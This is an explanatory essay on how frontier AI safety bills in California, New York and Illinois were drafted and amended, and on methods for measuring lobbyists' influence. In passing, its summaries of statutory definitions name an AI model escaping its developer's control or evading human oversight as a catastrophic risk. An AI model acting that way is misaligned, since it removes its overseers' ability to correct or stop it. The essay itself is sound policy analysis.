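# Nonprofits, academics and AI developers in the making of frontier AI safety laws

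## What are frontier AI safety bills, and who can change their text?

Frontier AI safety bills are proposed laws meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful general-purpose AI models. They put duties on the companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The first to draw wide attention was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted such laws, and members of Congress have also taken up the subject. Nonprofits proposed several of the bills, scientists debated them publicly, and developers and their trade groups negotiated over the wording.

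### Who the bills cover and what they require

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on which New York and Illinois later drew, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in July 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's law applies if people in California can use the model, regardless of the developer's home state.

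The bills also cover a narrow range of harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring software, no matter how many people it affects.

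Legislators have used a fairly small set of tools to reduce these risks, mainly the safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish such a plan and follow it, and the state can punish a developer that breaks its plan. The plan must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which a thief would need to run the model). But the law sets no standard for any of this. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage such risks.

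Incident reports give the government information a company might prefer to keep private. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois set a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours. Whistleblower protection helps employees give the government such information. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.

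In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer follows the law and its own framework. Illinois is the first state to require one every year. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, says an auditor could confirm that a company did everything in its framework even though its model was still risky to release.

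The bills also set penalties for companies that break their rules. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general must seek in court. An early version of SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). For a model that cost $200 million by that measure, a first fine could have reached $20 million. The same version provided for payments to people harmed by a model (liability) and allowed courts to order a model shut down or deleted. How far the state may act before anyone has been hurt (pre-harm enforcement) became one of the main points of dispute.

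### How a California bill becomes law

Anyone can suggest a bill in California, but only one of the state's 120 legislators can introduce it, and that legislator is called the author. The sponsor is the person or group that developed the proposal and campaigns for it, a role that the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines. In Congress, by contrast, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill, and reporters in Illinois and New York also use the word that way. A press release on SB 1047 from Senator Scott Wiener's office uses the Californian terms. Wiener was the author, three other senators were coauthors, and three outside groups were the sponsors.

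A sponsor may bring a bare idea or a full draft, and lawyers at the Office of Legislative Counsel put it into legal form. They do the same for each later amendment. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, disagrees with critics who say that sponsors run the bills and that legislators barely understand them. He argues that the staff of the legislator carrying the bill write the background papers, deal with opponents and negotiate with committees. Micheli is a lobbyist himself, and his answer covers who does the work and who holds formal authority, but a legislator can still defer to a sponsor on every point of substance.

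A bill normally waits 30 days after introduction. The Rules Committee of the author's house then sends it to one or more policy committees, chosen by subject. SB 53 went first to the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee, which approved it 13–0 in March 2025, and then to the Senate's Judiciary Committee, which approved it 13–0 in April (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025).

The policy committee is the first place where other people can readily change the author's text. Its staff write a public analysis of the bill, which usually names the groups for and against. At a public hearing, the author presents the bill and each side speaks briefly. Members can pass the bill, pass it with amendments, set it aside or vote it down. Most authors would rather accept a change than lose the vote, so the record may list an amendment that a chair or an opponent wanted as the author's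 own. The Senate's glossary uses the term "hostile amendments" only for those the author opposes. Committfee amendments can also strengthen a bill. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to SB 53 that its staff described as strengthening it.

Outside groups bargain at this stage by sending letters. A company or trade association can support or oppose a bill outright, or it can declare itself "opposed unless amended" and list the changes that would end its opposition. In a "support if amended" letter, it promises or hints at support in return for the listed changes.

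The great majority of bills cost the state money, and these go next to the appropriations committee. They include frontier AI bills such as SB 53, which California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year enforcing. The committee moves any bill with more than a negligible cost onto its "suspense file" and leaves it there for weeks. According to KQED, legislative leaders decide behind closed doors twice a year, in May and August, which of these bills survive, then announce the results at a single hearing, mostly without a public vote or debate.

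This is the most opaque point in the process. CalMatters (2025) reported that about a third of the 830 bills on the file in the summer of 2024 died there, and that for most bills only lobbyists, some staff, lawmakers and the governor's policy team learn exactly why. While bills wait, lobbyists talk to committee staff and especially to the chair. The public cost estimates and analyses do not include the reasons for the decision, but Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly's committee, objects to calling the process secretive because anyone can read those documents and send in comments. Assemblymember Corey Jackson, whose child tax credit bill died on the file, could not say who had killed it.

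Bills that survive a suspense hearing may come out with different wording. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2025), an official list of results, records the outcome for a cannabis and hemp bill as "do pass with author's amendments" and briefly states the subject of the changes, but does not name who asked for them. Wiener's largest set of cuts to SB 1047 came on 15 August 2024, the day of the Assembly's suspense hearing.

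From there the bill goes to the floor, where members can still amend it and it needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly to pass. The other house then repeats the sequence of policy committee, appropriations committee and floor. If it changes the text, the first house must vote on whether to accept the new version, a step called concurrence. Amendments made late in the session leave little time for anyone to respond. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025. The Assembly made new amendments on 5 September, its privacy committee took the bill up again on the 11th, and the full Assembly passed it on the 12th. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Senate concurred by 29–8 on the 13th. The privacy committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

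The governor acts last and has 12 days to decide on a bill, or 30 for the many that arrive at the end of the session. He can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He can strike out or reduce spending but cannot change anything else, so if he wants different wording, the legislature has to adopt it before the bill reaches him. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto.

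New York's governor can bargain over a bill's text after the legislature has passed it. She offers to sign the bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second one, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the bill's authors and their staffs negotiate in private. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) found only a handshake holding them to the deal. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power on the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI bill. She first proposed replacing its text with one that City & State New York (2025) said matched SB 53 almost word for word.

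### The organisations

Four nonprofits have repeatedly sponsored or advocated for these bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. It describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organisation and was founded in July 2023, about seven months before the bill was introduced. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020 while in high school, according to Encode's profile of her, *Sneha Revanur*.

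Economic Security California Action also co-sponsored both bills. Its director, Teri Olle, presented SB 1047 more as a way to hold "Big Tech" accountable than as a way to prevent catastrophe. The third sponsor of SB 1047 was the Action Fund. For SB 53 it was the Secure AI Project, which later helped shape the Illinois law.

American tax law explains why a charity such as the Center for AI Safety would have a separate lobbying arm. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its work and must stay out of election campaigns. An organisation under section 501(c)(4) cannot offer donors that deduction, but it may lobby without limit for its cause. A group with both can fund research from deductible gifts and a lobbying campaign in Sacramento from other money.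 A 501(c)(4) can also keep its donors' names private, which Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises where such groups pass money to election campaigns.

Developers lobby both in their own names and through associations, and developers and associations do not always agree. TechNet is a coalition of technology executives, Chamber of Progress is a trade group for technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce represents businesses in general. All three opposed SB 1047. Anthropic supported SB 53, but Chamber of Progress opposed it outright and the other two opposed it unless it was amended. In Illinois, TechNet objected to mandatory audits in a bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic backed.

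Academics have no set role in this procedure. They have testified and signed open letters. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, some wrote an expert report for him that Wiener used as the basis for SB 53.

### The bills by date

- **SB 1047, California.** Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.
- **SB 53, California.** Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.
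- **RAISE Act, New York.** Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, with Senator Andrew Gounardes carrying it in the other house. The legislature passed it that June, and Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
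- **SB 315, Illinois.** The legislature passed it in May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out.
- **Federal bills.** Congress has not enacted a frontier AI safety law. Its members disagree over preemption, that is, whether a federal law should override the state ones. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would do so.

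## How can one tell who shaped a bill?

An organisation influenced a bill if the bill would have failed, read differently or never existed without that organisation. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without it, so they infer influence from what people wanted, what they did and what happened to the text. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares the methods political scientists use and finds serious faults in all of them, though he thinks careful researchers can still learn a good deal.

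### Agenda, wording and passage

Outside groups can affect which subjects legislators take up, how a bill is worded, and whether it gets through the legislature and past the governor. An organisation may do well at one of these and badly at the others.

In California, outside sponsors' influence begins with which bills are introduced. According to *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), which draws on the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, 40 percent of introduced bills and more than 60 percent of those that became law listed an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills also passed more often than similar bills without a sponsor, though part of the gap may arise because groups sponsor ideas they expect to pass.

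In June 2024 CalMatters counted how often California bills advanced or died as organisations wished, covering every organisation that had stated a position on at least 25 bills since January 2023. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office ranked first, getting the outcome it wanted on 31 of 35 bills. The League of California Cities got its way on 55 percent. Its legislative director, Jason Rhine, objected that the League also changes bills before they pass and discourages others before anyone introduces them. A developer could make the same complaint if it opposed a frontier AI bill and won most of the changes it wanted, because this method would still count the bill's passage as a defeat.

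### What the records can prove

Successive versions of a bill show which words changed and when, to within a few days, but not who asked for the changes. The San Francisco Public Press noted in its reporting on SB 53 that the California Legislature publishes no online record of who changes bills. The versions also leave out anything the author gave up before introducing the bill.

Committee analyses also list supporters and opponents, and often the sponsor. But *Interest groups often write legislation* (2013), a Sacramento Bee article that appeared in Lake Tahoe News, reported that no rule required anyone to disclose a sponsor. Committees listed sponsors inconsistently, and lobbyists and lawmakers decided privately whether to advertise the connection. Dan Schnur, a politics specialist at the University of Southern California, said legislators would publicize support from firefighters or nurses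 but probably not from tobacco companies. Committee staff did, however, name the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds as the sponsor of a bill in the 2001–02 session.

An organisation's position letter is the best evidence of what it asked for, because the letter records the requested change and the date. If a phrase from the letter appears in the next version of the bill, that is fairly strong evidence of a connection. But organisations also use these letters to negotiate, so a company may ask for more than it expects to get, or object to a definition when it would prefer no law at all.

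Lobbying filings mostly show who paid whom. In California, employers of lobbyists file reports that the public can search in Cal-Access, the Secretary of State's database. The form, the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Report of Lobbyist Employer or Report of Lobbying Coalition* (2016), includes a list of the bills the employer "actively lobbied". Employers may describe a bill instead of giving its number, according to the commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019). They must also disclose the total they paid each lobbying firm during the period, under a rule in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. A company that lobbied on twenty bills can therefore report one sum for all of them, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was spent on the AI bill.

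California has considered requiring lobbying reports to state the client's position on each bill. A July 2021 draft of SB 459, a bill on lobbying disclosure, included this requirement, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Bill Analysis* (2021). In the final version, as the Board describes it, the requirement applies to payments for advertisements about a bill. An advertiser can still answer "support if amended" without naming the amendment.

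Federal lobbyists file a quarterly form, the LD-2. They list the issues and usually the bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, the lobbyists' names and a rounded total of income or spending. Lobbyists in New York also report the bills they worked on and the officials or bodies they lobbied. None of these forms has a field for the line a lobbyist wanted changed, so a company that wanted to fix a definition and one that wanted to kill the bill can file matching reports.

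Public-records requests might fill the gap, but legislatures can withhold much of their own correspondence, and the Public Press obtained only letters to committees when it asked about SB 53. The remaining option is interviews. A good interviewer can draw out details that nobody wrote down, but the people who know most also have reasons to give a slanted account. Lobbyists want their members to think they had influence, and officials want voters to think nobody swayed them. People also forget details and simplify events as they retell them. In research on European trade policy that Dür describes, nonprofits complained that business had far more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the nonprofits.

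### Preference attainment: scoring what each side got

Preference attainment measures how much of what an actor asked for appears in the final text. An early example is Mahoney's *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007). For the European part, Mahoney asked a random sample of lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which produced 26 issues, and then coded whether each outcome matched what the groups involved wanted.

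Later researchers instead measured how close the outcome was to what each advocate wanted. LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015) describes a study of 1,043 lobbying organisations and other advocates on 112 disputed issues. An advocate did well if the outcome was close to its ideal and far from the existing law. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) compared measures with and without a "reversion point", the policy that would apply if nothing passed, and showed that the choice of starting point affects the findings. For a state's first frontier AI bill, the reversion point is usually having no such law. If a developer wanted no law but got half the duties in a bill removed, it gained a lot compared with the introduced version but lost ground compared with existing law.

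Amendments allow a simpler calculation. List an actor's requests and give each a score *s*: 1 if the final text grants it, 0.5 if it grants part of it, and 0 if it grants none. Then give each request a weight *w* for its importance. The actor's result is the weighted share of requests met:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

It runs from 0 to 1. This method suits Anthropic's public letter on SB 1047 because the company stated its requests explicitly. In the invented example below, a nonprofit and a developer each make requests on the same three subjects.

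| Subject | Nonprofit asked for | Developer asked for | Final text | Nonprofit's score | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly outside audits | No outside audits | No outside audits | 0 | 1 |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees only | Protection for employees and contractors | 1 | 0 |
| Incident reports | A three-day deadline | A 15-day deadline and confidentiality | A three-day deadline and confidentiality | 1 | 0.5 |

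With equal weights, the nonprofit scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67, and the developer scores (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.5. If audits count three times as much as each of the other subjects, the nonprofit's score for the same bill falls to (0 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 0.4, and the developer's rises to (3 + 0 + 0.5) / 5, or 0.7. The developer scores higher whenever audits count more than 1.5 times as much as each of the other subjects.

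A researcher can produce the same reversal without changing the weights. Splitting the audit dispute into three items (whether to have audits, how often, and who sees the results) and counting every item equally gives 0.4 and 0.7. Dür notes that researchers need narrow items to be able to score them, so someone has to decide how to divide each dispute.

The scores also depend on whose priorities are used. If the nonprofit cares most about whistleblowers and the developer about audits, and each gives its own top issue triple weight, the nonprofit scores 0.8 and the developer 0.7. Both did well, as one would expect from a bargain in which each side gave up what it cared about least. The CalMatters figures include a real case of uneven priorities. The California Chamber of Commerce got its way on only 44 percent of 130 bills, yet 15 of the 19 bills it had labelled "job killers" in 2023 died.

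Dür describes a variant that compares actors two at a time. The actor whose position is closer to the final decision gets 1 point and the other gets 0, or each gets half a point if they tie. Ten organisations would need 45 comparisons. The method underrates actors who start from extreme positions, because it measures how close they were to the final decision, not how far they moved it. When its inventors applied it to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored much lower on influence than the EU and Japan, and Dür thinks this flaw may explain why.

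### Why a high score is not proof of influence

A high score shows that an organisation got what it asked for, but somebody else may have been the reason. Suppose that in the invented example a trade association, a university and the governor's staff had also wanted the audits removed. They and the developer would all score 1 on that item, even if the author had listened only to the governor's staff.

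Bill authors also make concessions before anyone asks. Dür gives the example of the EU's farm policy, where the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any reform. If a bill's author leaves liability out of the first draft because last year's opponents would fight it, those opponents have gained something valuable that won't appear in their letters or in the list of amendments. A legislator may also hold back without any lobbying, simply for fear that companies will invest elsewhere.

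Companies can raise their scores by asking for little. A company that requests three small clarifications, knowing the bill's author will accept them, scores a perfect 1. Another that asks the author to delete a whole section on liability, and gets half of it deleted, scores 0.5 even though it changed far more of the bill.

Low preference attainment scores can also mislead. Lobbyists often work against other lobbyists, so an organisation that won none of its requests may have prevented something worse. Keeping a bill alive doesn't change its text either. If a sponsor spends August persuading an appropriations chair to release a bill unchanged, it may have done more for the bill than anyone else that year, but its score would be the same if it had done nothing.

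### Process tracing: following the steps

In process tracing, a researcher tries to reconstruct the causal chain between a request and a result. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, what it did, whom it could reach, how officials responded, how closely the result matched what it wanted and whether it was satisfied. Dür's model case is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company leaders. Cowles argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the EU's single market. Her evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

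For a frontier AI bill, a strong chain of evidence would include a dated letter proposing a phrase, a later meeting with the bill author's staff, a new version of the bill containing the phrase, and confirmation from someone at the meeting of why it was added. Evidence of the meeting is usually missing. Dür warns researchers not to treat such a gap as evidence that nothing happened, because private meetings can leave gaps in the record whether or not anyone there was persuasive. It is also a mistake to treat a busy lobbying campaign as evidence of success, since some groups lobby partly to please their members.

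People can disagree about how much influence even a complete chain shows. One study in Dür's review concerned an oil companies' forum that had stopped the EU from setting up a compensation fund for oil pollution. The study judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees because the forum got what it wanted. His view seems better suited to AI bills, where a technical change to the definition of a frontier model can decide which companies the law covers.

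Process tracing tends to understate influence, and preference attainment tends to overstate it, so Dür recommends using both. He admits that this takes more work and that there is no rule for what to do when the two methods disagree.

### Text reuse: matching the words

Text-reuse analysis finds passages that documents share, much as plagiarism software does. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) applied it to Congress with an algorithm from genetics. The algorithm looks for a run of ten matching words and extends the match outward, raising the score for each further match and lowering it for each mismatch. It stops only when there are too many mismatches, so small edits do not hide a copied passage.

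The researchers divided 28,891 versions of bills from 2009 and 2010 into about 120,000 sections. They found that the health care law known as Obamacare contained many provisions from failed bills, including some by Republicans. One provision, which gave nursing mothers breaks at work to express milk, used nearly the same words as a Senate bill that never left committee. An ordinary history of the health care bill would not show that connection.

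The method also works for model bills, which an organisation writes in advance for legislators in any state to introduce. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state bills from 1995 to 2013. It estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from these proposals, less than 1 percent of all bills introduced and less than 1 percent of all bills enacted. Reporters working with the Center for Public Integrity ran a similar comparison over two years and found copycat bills in every state.

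An earlier study, Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (2014), relied on an internal list from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) instead of text matching. ALEC brings mostly Republican state legislators together with companies. It counted 231 enactments in 1995. Illinois legislators introduced 52 of its bills and enacted 11. California legislators introduced 41, but their state was among those that enacted the fewest, so ALEC could get bills introduced there without getting many passed. Its bills did better where legislators were conservative and had little time or staff for policy work. California's legislature is well staffed, yet most of its new laws list an outside sponsor, so a lack of staff cannot be the only reason legislators accept outside drafts. Hertel-Fernandez cautions that his documents cannot be used to distinguish what businesses truly wanted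 from what they asked for strategically, or to show that businesses caused the laws.

Text matching can also mislead. Standard legal phrases can inflate a score, a problem Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) had to deal with in *Text as Policy*, which compared 500,000 state bills. Rewriting borrowed text lowers the score. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ALEC's ideas home, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

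Legislators also copy from one another, so *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* compares model bills with other sources before judging their influence. Text matching would trace Governor Hochul's first proposed rewrite of the RAISE Act to SB 53, but not show who persuaded her to use California's wording.

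## Where did SB 1047 come from, and what did its sponsors put into it?

SB 1047 grew out of conversations that Scott Wiener, then San Francisco's state senator, had with people in the AI industry in 2023. That September he published an outline with most of the bill's main ideas, apparently before he had recruited any of the three sponsors. The sponsors helped turn the outline into a detailed bill, and legislative staff rewrote large parts of it the following summer.

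### The dinners and the outline

In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener recalled that lab employees and startup founders he trusted asked him to talk with them about AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where people worried that the labs' safety promises were not binding. In an earlier interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he said his work began around the start of 2023. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a film-maker's notes, mentions conversations as early as March of that year. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill, adds that its writer's former girlfriend once explained AI risk to Wiener. All these recollections date from after the bill became famous, and most come from people who wanted it to pass, but they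 broadly agree on the setting and the date.

The first document is SB 294 of September 2023, an "intent bill" that states what the legislature means to do but cannot become law in that form. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described a plan to cover companies according to the computing power they used for training. These companies would tell the state which dangers they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it too dangerous to make a model more capable. A reviewing body would assess the companies' plans and audit them where needed. The outline also included liability for companies that failed to take precautions, identity checks on large cloud customers, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Government Technology's *California Bill Could Create Agency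 to Regulate AI* reported that the regulator could be a new agency or an existing one.

The press release names one organisation that Wiener's office consulted, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. It mentions none of the later sponsors.

Wiener says he published the outline to get comments. He texted the link to investors and technology executives, including people he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. He also says he sent drafts of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it, and that some of them called it reasonable, but he would not name them, so nobody can check this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiener also used the outline to look for organisations to help write the full bill, and contacted the three sponsors as part of that search.

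### What each sponsor contributed

Calvin says the sponsors put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He also says Wiener was deeply involved in the details and keen to understand every choice. It is unclear whether Calvin meant his own organisation or all three sponsors, and no public draft shows who wrote which clause.

Between the outline and the bill, somebody seems to have added a numerical computing threshold, dollar figures for damage, a procedure for deciding whether a model was safe, and deadlines for reports. The Action Fund is the most likely source of the technical parts, since it was the only sponsor with a technical research organisation behind it. Astral Codex Ten offers the same explanation as a guess. Some of the detail also came from President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, after the outline and before the bill. Wiener said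 the bill drew heavily on the order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. The bill used the order's computing threshold, and Calvin says it addressed the same three kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that evade human control.

Encode Justice mainly contributed campaigners. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, praising the "youth input" in the bill, but does not link that input to any provision. Encode's letter to the Senate defended testing, cybersecurity and monitoring, which the other supporters also wanted. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, credits Encode with later recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors'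 union. That may have helped the bill's chances, but it is not evidence that Encode wrote any of the text.

Economic Security California Action's priority was CalCompute, a state-run computing cluster for training and studying large models that universities, startups and community groups could use. To show why they might need it, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quoted Washington Post figures that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. In a February 2024 press release, Economic Security California Action (2024) argued that people with promising ideas in science and medicine could not afford the computing power to pursue them. When the Senate passed the whole bill 32–1 in May, the group put CalCompute in the headline of its statement.

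CalCompute was already in the 2023 outline, and Wiener's office said then that it built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Astral Codex Ten instead credits Economic Security California Action with inventing CalCompute, and says the sponsors combined their wish lists in one bill. The organisation may have suggested the idea to Wiener privately before the outline, but Calvin's account suggests that it joined afterwards.

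Economic Security California Action can more plausibly be credited with the bill's lesser-known price rules, which required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate between customers. Wiener's office did not mention these rules when it described the outline, but they appeared in SB 1047. The Senate analysis defends them by quoting at length from the group's letter, which argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models while owning businesses that could benefit from preferential deals. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing and subject of the rules are both consistent with the group's involvement.

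CalCompute lasted longer than most of SB 1047, partly because few people opposed it. Even Chamber of Progress praised it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, worried that the cluster would depend on donations from the companies the state was trying to regulate. After the veto, Wiener put CalCompute and the whistleblower rules into the first version of SB 53 because they had been the least controversial parts of SB 1047. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces the new bill's March 2025 text, under which a consortium would design a framework for the cluster, preferably within the University of California. CalCompute was still in SB 53 when Newsom signed it.

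### The bill in spring 2024

The version of SB 1047 that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 2 April 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and other models likely to perform as well as those. Wiener told the committee that the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations. Encode put the cost of training a model above the threshold at $100 million or more.

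Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. This meant making any of the following much easier:

- creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- causing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
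- causing at least $500 million of damage through crimes the model commits on its own;
- threats of comparable severity.

A developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities in its model made a "positive safety determination", certified it to the state under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most of the other duties. By June the bill called this a "limited duty exemption" and required "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, a standard it defined as less than full or practical certainty.

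Before training, a developer that could not rule out these dangers had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy, and write a safety and security protocol explaining its tests and precautions. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not start training. After training, it had to test the model and add safeguards, and it could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause such harm. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

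These documents went to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. In the spring version of the bill, developers without a positive safety determination had to implement the Division's safety guidance, so Wiener understated its role when he later told Frazier and colleagues that it had very little authority beyond adjusting the computing threshold.

The bill also regulated companies that rent out computing power. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computers for. The cloud company had to keep these records for seven years and be able to shut everything down in an emergency.

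Under the bill, the attorney general would enforce these rules, with penalties tied to the cost of developing the model. Courts could order a developer to delete a model only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to escape liability, a court could hold its affiliates responsible too. Developers could not stop employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or punish them for doing so, and the attorney general could publish the complaints.

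### New duties or old promises?

Calvin describes the bill as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect the weights. Two of them also published more detailed policies before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and for a pause in training if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated models on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ruled out releasing any that still scored too high after safeguards.

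| Idea | Earlier form | What SB 1047 added |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | White House commitments; Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | Certification to the state |
| Protecting model weights | White House commitments | A legal duty with penalties |
| Written safety plan | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | A duty to follow the plan and give the state a copy |
| Holding back dangerous models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, by their own standards | A legal standard of "unreasonable risk" |
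| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Biden's executive order, for reports to the federal government | Safety duties for models above it |

The White House commitments that the Senate analysis quotes do not include a shutdown capability, checks on cloud customers, price rules or a state regulator. Calvin also cites commitments that companies made in Seoul, but those came in May 2024, three months after Wiener introduced the bill.

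The outline and Anthropic's policy appeared in the same month, so the outline did not simply copy the policy. People who worked with the labs were already discussing the idea. Wiener's office used the phrase "responsible scaling" for the outline, and in the same press release Christiano recommended that labs have clear policies for spotting and reacting to early signs of danger. In its letter to the Senate, the Center for AI Safety notes that METR, a nonprofit that had been part of Christiano's organisation, did early safety testing on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

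Outsiders did not invent SB 1047's central safety duties, most of which leading companies already carried out, but making them binding was a large change. A company can rewrite its own policy or decide for itself that a risk is acceptable, and the companies had never agreed to let a court judge how well they carried out these duties. In Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, Wiener said that nobody outside knew exactly what the companies were doing and that some took safety less seriously than others. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill went further than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law, partly because it also covered models that customers had fine-tuned.

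### What committee staff rewrote

By June 2024 Wiener had amended the bill to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train, because cheaper computing would otherwise have brought more and more models under the law, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*. He had also narrowed the shutdown duty after complaints from open-source developers, who let anyone download their models and cannot switch off the copies.

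The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed a much longer set of changes for its hearing on 18 June. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), explains most of them one by one, so this is the best-documented rewrite of the bill.

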